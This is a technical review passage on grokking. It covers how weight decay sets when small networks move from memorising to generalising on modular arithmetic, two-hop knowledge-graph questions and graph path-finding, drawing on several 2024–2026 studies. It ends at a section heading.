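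These accounts say which solution the network moves towards, but not how it acquires the features that solution needs. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, argue that weight decay also supplies the training signal for them. In a network trained with squared error, weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets even after every answer is correct. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the missing fraction of any one pattern in the targets is approximately

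2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

Here Λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights can move the output along that pattern, and λ is rescaled to match the units of the loss. When Λ is 198 times λ, 1% of the pattern is missing, compared with half when Λ is twice λ. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the patterns with the smallest Λ. For modular addition, the useful patterns are sines and cosines like those that Nanda and colleagues found.

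The remaining error produces a gradient that strengthens the features for the missing pattern, while weight decay weakens all features. If the gradient strengthens those features faster than weight decay weakens them, Λ rises until the pattern is strong enough to change the answers on unseen pairs. The speed again depends on ηλ, but here a small gradient drives the change throughout the plateau, whereas the simple half-life argument treats the gradient as negligible.

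Pracher and colleagues tested the timing on 1,890 one-layer transformers, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 values of λ. They trained each one for 60,000 steps on addition modulo 23, with the same random seed and the same 368 of the 529 pairs. Among the networks that generalised, the time to reach 80% test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). The product of ηλ and that time had a median of 0.920, or about 1.3 half-lives. The theory assumes that scaling all the weights together scales the output by a fixed power. The transformers violate this assumption, so the match suggests that the timing rule also holds in cases its derivation does not cover.

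The 80% threshold matters because a network could score about 71% by learning only that the order of a and b doesn't matter. Pracher and colleagues held out every pair whose difference a − b took one of seven values, but for five of those values the training set contains the swapped pair (b, a), which has the same answer. For a larger grid of 7,560 simpler feed-forward networks, they instead measured when test accuracy first reached 10%, which a network could do by learning that symmetry alone.

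The paper also gives settings for one example of each outcome in the feed-forward grid. The half-lives below follow from those settings:

| Outcome after 24,000 steps | η | λ | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0.87 | 0.000033 | 24,200 |
| Generalisation, with 90% test accuracy at step 8,300 | 2.36 | 0.000118 | 2,480 |
| Forgetting, with training accuracy falling from 95% to 20% | 1.43 | 0.00125 | 387 |
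| No fit to the training data | 28.7 | 0.00019 | 127 |

The memorising network trained for only about one half-life, so it may have needed more training. The forgetting network trained for 62 half-lives, and more training would not have helped, because weight decay was strong enough to undo even the fit to the training data. The last network has less weight decay than the forgetting one. Its problem is the learning rate, which is above about 19, the value at which training in this grid became unstable.

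In theory, a network in a narrow band between about λ = 0.00070 and λ = 0.00084 in this grid can also fit its training data but never strengthen the right features enough to generalise. Pracher and colleagues obtained these limits by fitting constants to the outcomes of the same grid, so the limits are not an independent prediction of those outcomes.

Agreement on timing is not enough to distinguish the theories because, as Pracher and colleagues acknowledge, linear models whose features never change also show delays proportional to 1/(ηλ). They therefore tested the effect of changing the features directly, using 40 pairs of networks learning addition modulo 97. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair received an extra penalty that pushed its features towards those of a previously trained network. Both networks then continued with identical settings and no penalty. The treated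 networks reached 50% test accuracy after 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This supports the view that part of the delay is time spent building features. However, the penalty changed many features at once and passed on information from a trained network, so the experiment does not isolate the feedback between error and features.

### Where the thresholds lie with AdamW

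Pracher and colleagues used plain gradient descent and squared error, but most transformer experiments use AdamW and cross-entropy. Verma (2026) mapped the outcomes in that more common setting in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*. In the main sweep, Verma trained four-layer transformers with 820,000 weights on half of the addition table modulo 97, at η = 0.001. The sweep covered 13 values of λ with 10 to 30 seeds each, for a total of 210 runs.

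Almost no network generalised at the lowest values of weight decay (λ). Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, 90–100% of networks generalised, and the time they needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as λ rose. At λ = 10, training collapsed and every attention head produced the same pattern. A curve fitted to the results gives a 50% chance of generalising at λ = 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200).

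Raising λ twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2, cut the delay by a factor of 13, whereas inverse proportion would give 20. The training half of the table fills about ten batches of 512 pairs. If an epoch is one pass through those batches, the delay was about 1.6 half-lives at λ = 0.1 and 2.4 at λ = 2. Both are much closer to the simple calculation than the 14 half-lives in Nanda and colleagues' run, which trained on a smaller share of the table.

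Neither Verma nor Pracher and colleagues require a minimum delay before they count a run as grokking. Their grokking regimes can therefore include networks whose training and test accuracy rose together. They also do not report the level of weight decay at which the delay disappears.

The lower threshold also depends on training time. Verma derives a formula in which the threshold is inversely proportional to training time, so training for twice as long should halve the weight decay a network needs. The formula contains a constant measured from finished runs, and for two of the five seeds it gave a threshold outside the confidence interval. The formula does fit a general pattern, though. In a second sweep, which stopped at 10,000 epochs, small transformers had a threshold of 0.0077. At that weight decay, the half-life is about 9,000 epochs, nearly the whole run.

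That second sweep tested all four arithmetic operations modulo 97 on two sizes of transformer, with seven values of λ and five seeds, for 280 runs in total. The number of networks that generalised rose from 7 of 40 at λ = 0.003 to all 40 at λ = 0.07. Subtraction was the hardest operation, with 49% of its runs generalising, compared with 70–73% for the other three. Verma then compared three other types of network on addition, with 70 runs each: Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary from token to token; LSTM, an older design of that kind; and a plain feed-forward network. In further runs, Mamba's threshold was 0.0163 for a smaller network on addition and 0.0191 for the original network on multiplication, both close to the Mamba figure in the table.

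| Network | Runs that generalised | λ at which half generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, four operations | 102 of 140 | 0.0077 |
| Larger transformer, four operations | 82 of 140 | 0.0128 |
| Mamba | 46 of 70 | 0.0144 |
| LSTM | 22 of 70 | 0.0365 |
| Feed-forward network | 13 of 70 | 0.0511 |

Every type of network needed a minimum amount of weight decay to generalise, but that minimum varied by a factor of nearly seven. At λ = 0.02, all ten Mamba networks generalised, one of ten LSTMs did, and no feed-forward network did. The networks also differed in size, so architecture alone may not explain the differences. Verma cites a March 2026 comparison by Manir and Rupa, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, for the conclusion that regularisation and optimisation matter more than architecture. The two results are compatible if architecture mainly changes how much weight decay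 a network needs. But an experimenter who compared architectures at a single λ could easily conclude, wrongly, that one of them can't grok.

The threshold is approximate even for one architecture. The two estimates for the small transformer, 0.0158 and 0.0077, have non-overlapping confidence intervals, which Verma attributes to the different mix of tasks and doses. In another part of the study, all ten untreated networks at λ = 0.015 generalised, although the main curve predicts slightly less than half. The upper limit also varies. At λ = 1, the small transformers generalised reliably, while networks with 85 million weights collapsed by epoch 3,000.

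### Late collapse

A network that has generalised can later lose that ability. Verma continued 20 runs on modular addition to 20,000 epochs, with five seeds at each of four weight decay values. All five networks kept their test accuracy at λ = 0.1, but one of five lost it at λ = 0.5, two at λ = 1 and one at λ = 2. In one long run at λ = 1 that Verma followed in detail, test accuracy fell to 46%. Prakash and Martin had reported a similar late collapse earlier in 2026 and called it anti-grokking. Unlike the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced by removing training data, this collapse occurs with the training set unchanged.

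Verma suggests that collapse is more common at higher doses, but 20 runs are too few to establish this. If the four collapses were distributed at random among the runs, there would be a 28% chance that none occurred at the lowest dose. There is also no dependable warning sign yet. Prakash and Martin diagnosed the collapse from an unusual spread in the sizes of the components of the weight matrices. In Verma's detailed run, that spread had already appeared by epoch 500, when the network was learning to generalise, and it lasted until the end. A classifier that predicted how a run would end from measurements at epoch 1,000 also missed the accuracy target Verma had set in advance.

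Training for longer, as is usually advised, can reveal grokking that a short run would miss. But if a network generalises and then collapses late in training, an experimenter who records only the final accuracy can't distinguish it from one that never generalised.

### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is not necessary for grokking. Power and colleagues' million-step division run used none. Boursier and colleagues describe its role as debated and cite several classification studies in which delayed generalisation appeared without it. In one of these, Lyu and colleagues report that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay. This fits Varma and colleagues' suggestion that gradient descent is itself weakly biased towards the general circuit, in which case weight decay would speed up a change that can also happen without it.

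Boursier and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. In gradient descent with a vanishing learning rate, a network that fits its targets exactly has zero gradient and stops changing. An experiment by Liu and colleagues appears to be a counterexample. They trained a network to predict a numerical property of small molecules, with initial weights three times the usual size and no weight decay. Its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps, which they attribute to implicit regularisation. The theorem does not apply to their network because they used Adam with ordinary step sizes. The claim may still be right for the idealised algorithm, but it doesn't carry over to training in practice.

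Other penalties can also replace weight decay. Pracher and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which penalties that favoured sparse or low-rank weights produced grokking-like transitions. Verma reports that Yıldırım (2026) removed the delay without weight decay by replacing learned attention with attention that weights every position equally. Verma therefore claims only that weight decay controls the outcome in a standard transformer, and did not test dropout or optimisers other than AdamW.

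Rounding can also prevent a network from grokking without weight decay. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if the right answer's logit is at least 22 higher than each of 112 wrong ones, the computed probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the gradient stops raising that logit. Weight decay makes this less likely because it limits the growth of the logits. Pracher and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues' *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) for numerical and logit-scaling effects in cross-entropy training. If rounding keeps a run from generalising, the failure is weak evidence of what the network would have done in exact arithmetic.

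Amounts of weight decay measured on arithmetic may not carry over to tasks that require chaining facts. Verma cites a 2026 study by Ali that found a critical window for weight decay during training on compositional tasks but not on modular arithmetic. Researchers have also varied weight decay on two-step graph questions, and have used none when training networks that store path-star graphs.

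## Two-step questions over a stored knowledge graph

A network has to store the edges of a knowledge graph one by one, but it can learn a general rule for chaining two of them. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether small transformers learn this rule, and their study contains the clearest case of grokking on graph paths. (A different Wang led the ALPINE study.)

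The knowledge graph is a random directed graph with 2,000 entities as nodes and 200 relations as edge labels. Every entity has 20 outgoing edges, each with a different relation and a randomly chosen endpoint, so the graph has 40,000 edges. Each edge is an atomic fact, such as (Ada, employer, Acme), which means that Ada works for Acme. If (Acme, city, Leeds) is also an edge, the inferred fact is (Ada, employer, city, Leeds), and Acme is the bridge entity. These names are illustrations, and the tokens in the experiment had no meaning.

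The network receives every token except the last and has to predict that token without outputting the bridge entity. The relations determine the route, so unlike in ALPINE's path task, the network doesn't have to choose between neighbours or plan ahead. It has to look up one edge and use the result to look up another in a single pass.

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 95% of the edges (38,000) to an in-distribution (ID) set and the other 2,000 to an out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The training data contained all 40,000 edges as atomic facts, plus a random sample of the inferred facts that chain two ID edges. The ID test used the remaining chains of two ID edges. The OOD test used chains of two OOD edges, which appeared in training only as atomic facts. In the main run, the ratio of inferred to atomic ID facts in training, φ, was 7.2, so the training data included 273,600 inferred facts.

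### Fifty times as long

The network had eight layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads. Its accuracy on the training facts passed 99% at around step 14,000, after about 23 passes through the data. Until then, its accuracy on the ID test had never exceeded 9.2%. ID accuracy then rose to almost perfect by roughly step 700,000, about 50 times as many steps as the network had needed to fit the training facts. On the OOD test, the network showed no sign of generalising, even after 2 million steps.

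The learning rate was 0.0001 and the weight decay 0.1, so a weight with no gradient would halve about every 69,000 steps. The network fitted its training data in a fifth of a half-life and generalised after about ten, compared with 14 in Nanda and colleagues' addition run and 1.6 to 2.4 in Verma's. The 2 million steps were 29 half-lives, which makes it less likely that OOD generalisation was merely late.

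The pattern did not depend on the size of the network or on giving each entity its own token. Larger networks generalised in fewer steps but had the same results on both tests. When each entity had a first and a last name, each shared with other entities, ID generalisation took longer but always occurred, while OOD accuracy stayed at zero.

### Two lookups in sequence

Wang and colleagues examined the network's computation with two methods, using 300 training examples at φ = 9. The logit lens takes a vector from partway through the network and sends it directly to the output step, skipping the remaining layers. The token with the highest score indicates what the vector encodes. Causal tracing then measures whether the answer depends on that vector, in three runs:

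1. The network answers the original question, such as (Ada, employer, city), and the researchers record its vectors.
2. They change one input token so that the answer changes, for example from "employer" to "school", and record the vectors again.
3. They repeat the original run but replace one vector with its counterpart from the changed run.

The share of examples in which the replacement changes the prediction measures how strongly the answer depends on the vector.

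After grokking, the first five layers look up the first edge and place the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The second relation stays at its own position. The last three layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the second edge.

The logit lens could already decode the bridge entity at the first relation's position before grokking began. During grokking, the answer came to depend much more on the vector at that position, and the second relation became easier to decode at its own position. Wang and colleagues therefore think that grokking consists mainly of building the second lookup. Before grokking, the network probably mapped the whole question directly to a memorised answer.

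Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) explain in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* why the bridge entity appears early. The vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the vector at "employer" is the same in the one-step question (Ada, employer) as in the two-step question (Ada, employer, city). Training on the atomic fact that Ada's employer is Acme is therefore enough to encode Acme in that vector.

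### Why OOD questions fail

The last three layers have their own weights and cannot read edges from the weights of the first five, so they need a second copy of every edge they look up. Storing that copy helps in training only if the edge is the second step of some training question, and no OOD edge is. Wang and colleagues found that the bridge entity and the second relation were in their usual places when the network answered OOD questions, so the first lookup had worked and the second had failed.

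If separate storage is the problem, a network that uses the same weights for both lookups should do better. The researchers tested this at φ = 12.6 by giving the last four layers the same weights as the first four. OOD accuracy now rose, though much more slowly than ID accuracy. The result supports their explanation, but sharing weights also halves the number of separately trained layers, so storage was not the only thing that changed.

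*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that a looped transformer, which runs its vectors through the same layers more than once, improved OOD accuracy but did not make it perfect. It reports that earlier work on the same kind of dataset reached nearly 100% by training networks to write out the bridge entity before the answer. Once the network has written "Acme", that word is an ordinary input token, so the lower layers can look up the next edge from it.

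An ordinary transformer can also pass an OOD test if the task doesn't need two lookups in sequence. Wang and colleagues gave each of 1,000 entities 20 attributes, such as age, each with 20 possible values. The network had to learn these values and decide whether one entity's value was smaller than, equal to or larger than another's. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it did so on both ID and OOD questions. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers do both at once and the upper layers only compare the results. The network therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, where training on atomic facts puts it.

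In a harder version, training omitted the OOD values and instead included 108,000 comparisons between OOD and ID entities. The network correctly answered 99.3% of the test questions about pairs of OOD entities. It had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons, although it was never trained to output them.

### Counting what each circuit stores

Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument requires the general circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one. On this graph, we can estimate the difference by counting stored facts. At φ = 7.2, a network that memorises everything it is taught about ID edges stores 38,000 atomic and 273,600 inferred facts, or 311,600 in all. The general circuit stores each ID edge once in the lower layers and at most once more in the upper layers, for a total of at most 76,000 entries. Every entry names one of 2,000 entities, so the entries are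 comparable in size.

The general circuit's maximum stays the same as φ rises, while the memorising circuit grows:

| φ | Inferred facts in training | Share of possible ID chains | Facts to memorise | Memorised facts per fact in the general circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 243,200 | 3.2 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 311,600 | 4.1 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 380,000 | 5.0 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 516,800 | 6.8 |
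| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 722,000 | 9.5 |

A higher φ should therefore shorten the delay, and it did. At φ = 18 the network reached 96.7% on the ID test before its training accuracy had levelled off, so there was almost no delay left. A larger weight decay λ should also shorten the delay. When Wang and colleagues varied it at φ = 9, ID generalisation came earlier with larger values and later with smaller ones. This confirms the direction of the effect, but they did not fit a formula to the delays, so they didn't test whether the delay is inversely proportional to λ, as it was in modular addition.

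The count is only a proxy. It leaves out the weights that carry out the lookups, though these matter less as the number of facts grows. The study also did not compare the weight norms of the two circuits.

### Ratio, coverage or size

Wang and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the distribution of the training data, whereas earlier work had linked it to a critical amount of data. To separate the two, they kept φ at 9 and changed the number of entities, so that the numbers of atomic and inferred facts scaled together. The gap between fitting the training data and generalising stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero.

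This follows from the storage count. If the graph has A ID edges, memorising takes (1 + φ)A facts and the general circuit takes at most 2A. The ratio of the first to the second is at least (1 + φ)/2, which doesn't depend on A. The result is consistent with Varma and colleagues' critical size, which applied to one fixed addition table. On a larger graph, both circuits have more edges to store, so a single graph could have a critical number of inferred facts that rises with the size of the graph. The experiment only rules out a critical number that is the same for every graph.

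Wang and colleagues measured the gap in epochs. With a fixed batch size, an epoch on a graph twice as large takes twice as many steps, so the larger network went through about twice as many half-lives before it generalised. The half-life formula alone does not predict this.

It is also unclear whether the ratio φ itself matters or the share of possible ID chains that the network sees in training. An ID edge ends at an entity with 20 outgoing edges, about 19 of them ID, so it can begin about 19 ID chains. The whole graph has about 722,000 such chains, and φ can't exceed about 19. At φ = 7.2, the network has seen 38% of the possible chains. Every graph in the size experiment had 20 edges per entity, so a given φ always corresponded to the same share. With 40 edges per entity, φ = 7.2 would cover only 19% of the chains, but the study did not include such a graph.

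The comparison task suggests that a large share isn't always necessary. The network generalised at φ = 7.2, which covers less than 1% of the task's about 16 million ordered pairs of ID facts. However, comparing two of 20 values is much easier than finding one edge among 38,000.

φ is also the average number of training questions in which an ID edge serves as the second step. In a random sample, those numbers roughly follow a Poisson distribution with mean φ. At φ = 7.2, only about 28 of the 38,000 edges would never serve as a second step, compared with about 14,000 at φ = 1. If the upper layers store only the edges they have needed, this average could matter more than the overall ratio.

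### Which step fails

Ye and colleagues tested the role of the second step directly, on a graph with the same dimensions and at φ = 7.2. They chose some ID edges and removed every training question that used them as the second step, though the same edges still appeared as first steps. The network failed on test questions that needed those edges as the second step, while its performance on other questions was unaffected. It also learned to use an edge as the second step sooner when more training questions had used it in that position.

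They then divided the test questions by whether each step used an ID or an OOD edge:

| First edge | Second edge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | Generalised after memorisation |
| OOD | ID | Generalised later still |
| ID | OOD | Did not generalise |
| OOD | OOD | Did not generalise |

Wang and colleagues' OOD test contains only the last kind, so the two studies agree. The storage explanation correctly predicts that an OOD edge can serve as the first step, because the lower layers hold it, but it doesn't explain the extra wait.

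During that wait, the logit lens could already read the bridge entity in 81% of cases when an OOD edge led to it. Ye and colleagues compared the vectors for the same bridge entity across different questions. The vectors from ID edges formed a cluster first. The vectors from OOD edges joined it later, and accuracy on these questions rose as they did. A vector from which the bridge entity can be read may therefore still be in a form that the second lookup cannot use.

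The late alignment also depended on the training data. With the total number of edges fixed, it occurred when 80% of the edges were ID, but not at 50% or 30%. It also did not occur when the researchers removed the atomic facts for ID edges. An OOD first step seems to require atomic facts, but ID generalisation does not. A network trained only on inferred facts still passed the ID test, though it took longer.

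### Teaching the network that Acme is Acme

An ordinary transformer can sometimes answer OOD questions without shared layers. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks only on single edges. They then added examples in which the network has to repeat a bridge entity, such as Acme → Acme. Without these examples, nothing in training requires the network to relate "Acme" as an answer to "Acme" as an input. The networks failed the two-step test without the identity examples and often passed it with them.

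Lin and colleagues explain the effect with a much simpler model, which adds up one row of scores for each input token and chooses the answer with the highest total. The following scores come from an example in their proof. They fit all the one-step and identity examples:

| Input token | Acme | Other companies | Leeds | Other cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Acme | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
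| employer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| city | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For (Ada, employer, city), Leeds scores 1, Acme and the other cities score 0.5, and the other companies score −0.5. Leeds scores highest because Ada's row contains 0.5 for Leeds, although no training example links the two. Ada's row is exactly half of Acme's. Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which rows share patterns in this way, and the identity examples give Acme's row high values for both Acme and Leeds. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that this simple model answers every two-step question correctly when there is one first-step relation and the number of entities is large. It also proves that the model fails without the identity examples.

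This is a shortcut, since the model never looks up Acme. If we leave out "employer" and ask only (Ada, city), Leeds still scores highest, with 1.5 against 1 for the other cities. Lin and colleagues found a similar direct link in pretrained language models. After fine-tuning, the right answer became more likely even when the prompt omitted the first relation.

The shortcut also has a drawback, because GPT-2-style networks and three newer designs performed worse as the number of first-step relations rose from one to nine. In the graph Wang and colleagues used, about 400 two-step paths leave each entity, so identity examples might help much less there. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the vector for (Ada, employer) closer to the one for Acme, much like the alignment Ye and colleagues observed. With enough regularisation, the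 network may do something closer to two real lookups.

### Fake grokking and new facts

Even in networks that share layers, a late rise in OOD accuracy can have different causes. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on a graph with the same dimensions and the same 95/5 split, at φ = 18. At this ratio the delay on ID questions almost disappears, so the grokking they studied was on the OOD test. Their network fitted the training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the right bridge entity in OOD questions. The network then began to answer these questions correctly, and accuracy levelled off after a million steps.

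They then trained a network with extra two-step questions that paired each OOD edge in the test with an ID edge, keeping the OOD edge in the same position as in the test. This network mastered the test within 300,000 steps, and the logit lens showed the bridge entity for every correct answer. He and colleagues conclude that grokking gradually brings memorised facts into a path that the network already uses for ID questions, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

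However, the extra questions turn the out-of-distribution test into an in-distribution one, because each edge has now appeared in other combinations during training. The experiment shows that better coverage can replace long training, but it leaves open whether a network can quickly learn to combine edges it has seen only individually.

When the extra questions covered only the second step, test accuracy still rose long after training accuracy did, but the logit lens did not find the right bridge entity behind the answers. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The logit lens alone would be weak evidence of fake grokking, because a network might hold the bridge entity in a form the method can't detect, so they also tested whether the networks could use new facts.

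For this test, training continued on 2,000 new edges, together with 8,000 old ones and the two-step questions that the old edges allow. The networks in which the bridge entity had appeared could use a new edge as the first step almost immediately, but they could not use one as the second step, even when they had found the right bridge entity. The fake-grokked network memorised the new edges but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

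This result complicates the storage explanation. Shared layers make the weights that store a new edge available for both lookups, but the network could use the edge only in the first. The network seems to need separate training to find an edge from the input token "Acme" and to find it from an internal vector for Acme. He and colleagues tested only networks with shared layers and a few ways of adding data, so it isn't known how often fake grokking occurs elsewhere.

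### Real facts

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce the same transition with facts from Wikipedia. Their question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has only about one inferred fact for every two atomic facts (φ ≈ 0.5). They used a language model to generate more of both. For comparison questions about places, they increased the atomic facts from 120 to 1,000 and the inferred facts from 60 to 8,000, which raised φ to 8. A GPT-2 network with 124 million weights then answered almost all the comparison questions correctly. Even false synthetic facts could help. They attribute this to the network having to rely on the relations between facts.

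Adding questions alone can raise φ only up to a limit. Abramov and colleagues prove that on a large random graph, φ for two-step questions can't exceed roughly the average number of edges per entity. Real knowledge graphs are often sparse, so the researchers had to add edges as well as questions.

They cite Wang and colleagues for a minimum φ of about 3.6 for slow generalisation, but that study measured how fast networks generalise at different ratios and did not establish a minimum below which they never do. The near-perfect score is weaker evidence about chaining facts in sequence because it comes from comparison, the task on which an ordinary transformer can generalise even to out-of-distribution facts.

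### Longer chains

Each further step requires another lookup. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style networks on chains of two, three and four edges. The number of layers the networks needed grew linearly with chain length, as expected if each lookup takes its own layers, while the training data they needed grew exponentially. A curriculum, ordering the training data by difficulty, reduced this data requirement but did not remove it. On three-step questions, Ye and colleagues again found that an OOD edge worked only as the first step.

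Networks that repeat the same layers could avoid needing separate layers for each step. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) tested such networks on chains in a knowledge graph. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), they succeeded on OOD questions and also followed longer chains than those in training when the layers ran more times at test time.

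## Finding paths in one fixed graph with held-out pairs

To find a path, a network must select a neighbour at each step, but unlike in the two-hop task, it outputs each node before predicting the next. The ALPINE study by Wang and colleagues is the main experiment of this kind on a fixed graph. They trained transformers on source-target-path sequences from random directed graphs of 100 to 500 nodes and tested them on held-out pairs. The transformers ranged from one layer with one attention head to six layers with six heads, all with vectors of 120 numbers.

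### A score with two terms

The ideal procedure moves at each step to a random neighbour that can reach the target. It requires an adjacency table of the edges that exist and a reachability table of the nodes that can reach each target.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any graph, a transformer with one layer and one head can follow this procedure with an arbitrarily low error rate if its vectors have about as many entries as the graph has nodes. Attention retrieves the target's row of the reachability table, and the feed-forward layer supplies the current node's row of the adjacency table. The network adds the two rows, so a node that appears in both gets the highest score.

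The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To study training, the researchers simplified the network until only two learned tables remained, M for the current node and V for the target. If the current node is i and the target is t, the score of each candidate k is

score(k) = M(i, k) + V(t, k)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(k | i, t).

### What the gradient teaches

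Let N(i, t, k) be the number of times in the training data that k comes next when the current node is i and the target is t, and let N(i, t) be the total over all k. The gradient of the loss for one entry of the target table is

∂L/∂V(t, k) = −Σᵢ N(i, t, k) + Σᵢ N(i, t) · p(k | i, t)

The first sum counts how often k really came next on paths to t, and the second is how often the network predicts it on those same paths. Gradient descent moves the entry in the direction opposite to the gradient, which leaves three cases:

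- If no training path leads to t, both sums are zero and the entry never changes.
- If some paths lead to t but k never comes next on any of them, only the second sum remains. It is always positive, so the entry keeps falling.
- If k does come next on a path to t, the first sum outweighs the second whenever the entry is very low, so training pushes it back up.

The same holds for M(i, k), with sums over targets instead of current nodes. Training therefore separates the edges that appear in the data from all other pairs, and the observed reachable nodes from all other nodes. The formula does not raise V(D, B) by combining the edge B→C with the fact that C can reach D.

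Wang and colleagues add that learning unobserved reachability would increase the training loss. This is true of the simplified model, where V(t, k) affects the prediction at every current node, so raising it for a node k that never came next on the way to t takes probability away from the right answers. A deeper network, however, could raise B's score just for the case where the current node is A and the target is D. If that case never occurs in training, the loss doesn't penalise the change. The argument explains why training doesn't push a network towards chaining, but it doesn't rule out a six-layer network learning it.

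### The missing reason to choose B

The five-edge graph shows the effect. Suppose the training set contains the five direct edges and the paths A→B→C and B→C→D, and the test asks for a path from A to D. Four candidates for the node after A have something in their favour:

| Candidate | Edge from A in training | Observed for target D | Observed for D after adding G→B→C→D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
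| F | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Yes | Yes |

With the first training set, every candidate has exactly one of the two properties. The target does not help the network choose B over the dead end F, and the network might even jump to D along an edge that does not exist. Adding the path G→B→C→D makes B the only candidate with both properties, although the new path does not pass through A.

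The network could still answer the first version correctly by luck. B follows A in two training sequences and F in only one. If all entries start at zero and the six nodes are the only candidates, the first gradient step raises M(A, B) three times as much as M(A, F). But this preference for B would be the same for a target that can be reached only through F.

### Accuracy by degree

To test the prediction on larger graphs, Wang and colleagues sorted the test pairs by how far the source is from a node observed for the target. A pair has degree 0 if the source is observed for the target, degree 1 if one of the source's neighbours is, and degree 2 if a neighbour forms a degree-1 pair with the target. The last category contains all pairs further away. With the first training set above, (A, D) has degree 2. The extra path through G lowers its degree to 1.

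In most configurations, including networks with six layers and six heads, accuracy was much lower for pairs of degree 2 or higher than for pairs of lower degree. The 100-node graph had no test pairs beyond degree 2, so overall accuracy on it is weak evidence about longer chains of inference.

The weights of the one-layer networks agreed with the theory. When the networks predicted the next node, almost all their attention was on the target. Real edges had larger weights than non-edges, and the gap grew until the networks converged. On graphs of 100 and 200 nodes, reachable but unobserved pairs had almost the same weights as unreachable pairs.

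Across all test pairs, accuracy fell as the graphs grew, barely changed with the number of heads, and improved at most slightly with more layers. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to vector size, because vectors of 120 numbers have room for the tables of a 100-node graph but must compress those of larger graphs. This problem is separate from unobserved reachability because it also affects facts in the training data.

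The team repeated the experiment on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and each arrangement is a node in the graph. Networks trained on 80% of the pairs reached nearly 100% accuracy, even with vectors of 30 numbers. But the test set contained no pairs of degree 2 or more, so the high score does not contradict the failure on random graphs.

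### Joining path segments

Khona and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their networks joined pieces of different training paths into new routes. They trained separate networks for stepwise inference, in which the network writes out the path before stating whether one exists, and direct inference, in which it gives only the verdict. Stepwise inference was more accurate on random graphs like those in ALPINE, and its advantage was larger on layered graphs, where every edge leads from one layer to the next.

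On the layered graphs, they also limited training paths to those crossing fewer than Δ layers and tested on pairs at least Δ layers apart. Stepwise inference had a larger advantage when Δ was smaller.

Every connected test pair has an ALPINE degree of 2 or more. If Δ = 4, a training path starts at most three layers before its target, so the nodes after its start are at most two layers before the target. A test source is at least four layers before its target, so its neighbours are at least three layers before the target, and none of them can be an observed node. The same reasoning works for any Δ. This test therefore consists entirely of the kind of pair on which the ALPINE networks did badly.

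The results may diverge partly because Khona and colleagues scored only the final verdict here, which can be right even after an invalid route, whereas ALPINE counts only valid routes.

The graphs also differ in how easily a wrong step can put the target out of reach. In a layered graph, each step moves one layer forward, so a path can't jump past the target's layer. If the layers are densely connected, most neighbours lead to the target, so a network could take its first few steps almost at random and soon reach a node whose neighbours are observed for the target. In ALPINE's graphs, edges can skip ahead in the node order, and one such step can make the target unreachable. Neither study trained the same network on both kinds of graph, so this explanation is untested.

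The two studies agree on how the networks choose a step. Khona and colleagues reduced their network to a single attention layer and found that it attended mainly to the goal and the current node. They then replaced the network with a rule that adds one vector for the goal to one for the current node and picks the node whose embedding best matches the sum. On 500 held-out pairs, the rule was 99.8% accurate and the full network 99.6%. On another 2,000 pairs, the rule and the network produced identical paths more than 75% of the time. The rule uses the same two-term score as in ALPINE, but computes it from products of learned vectors instead of freely adjustable tables.

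That substitution could help with unobserved pairs. Khona and colleagues found that nodes farther from the goal match the goal vector less closely. If nodes with similar positions in the graph have similar vectors, a node can match a goal well without having appeared on a training path to it. But ALPINE's trained networks also used vectors, and at 200 nodes they gave unobserved reachable pairs almost no extra weight, so shorter vectors alone don't explain the difference.

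The distance pattern also explains why the networks tended to produce paths shorter than the average route between the same two nodes. During training, they first stopped using nonexistent edges, then began to end at the right node more often from about step 200. In ALPINE's terms, they learned the current-node table before the target table.

### Yes-or-no questions on grids and chains

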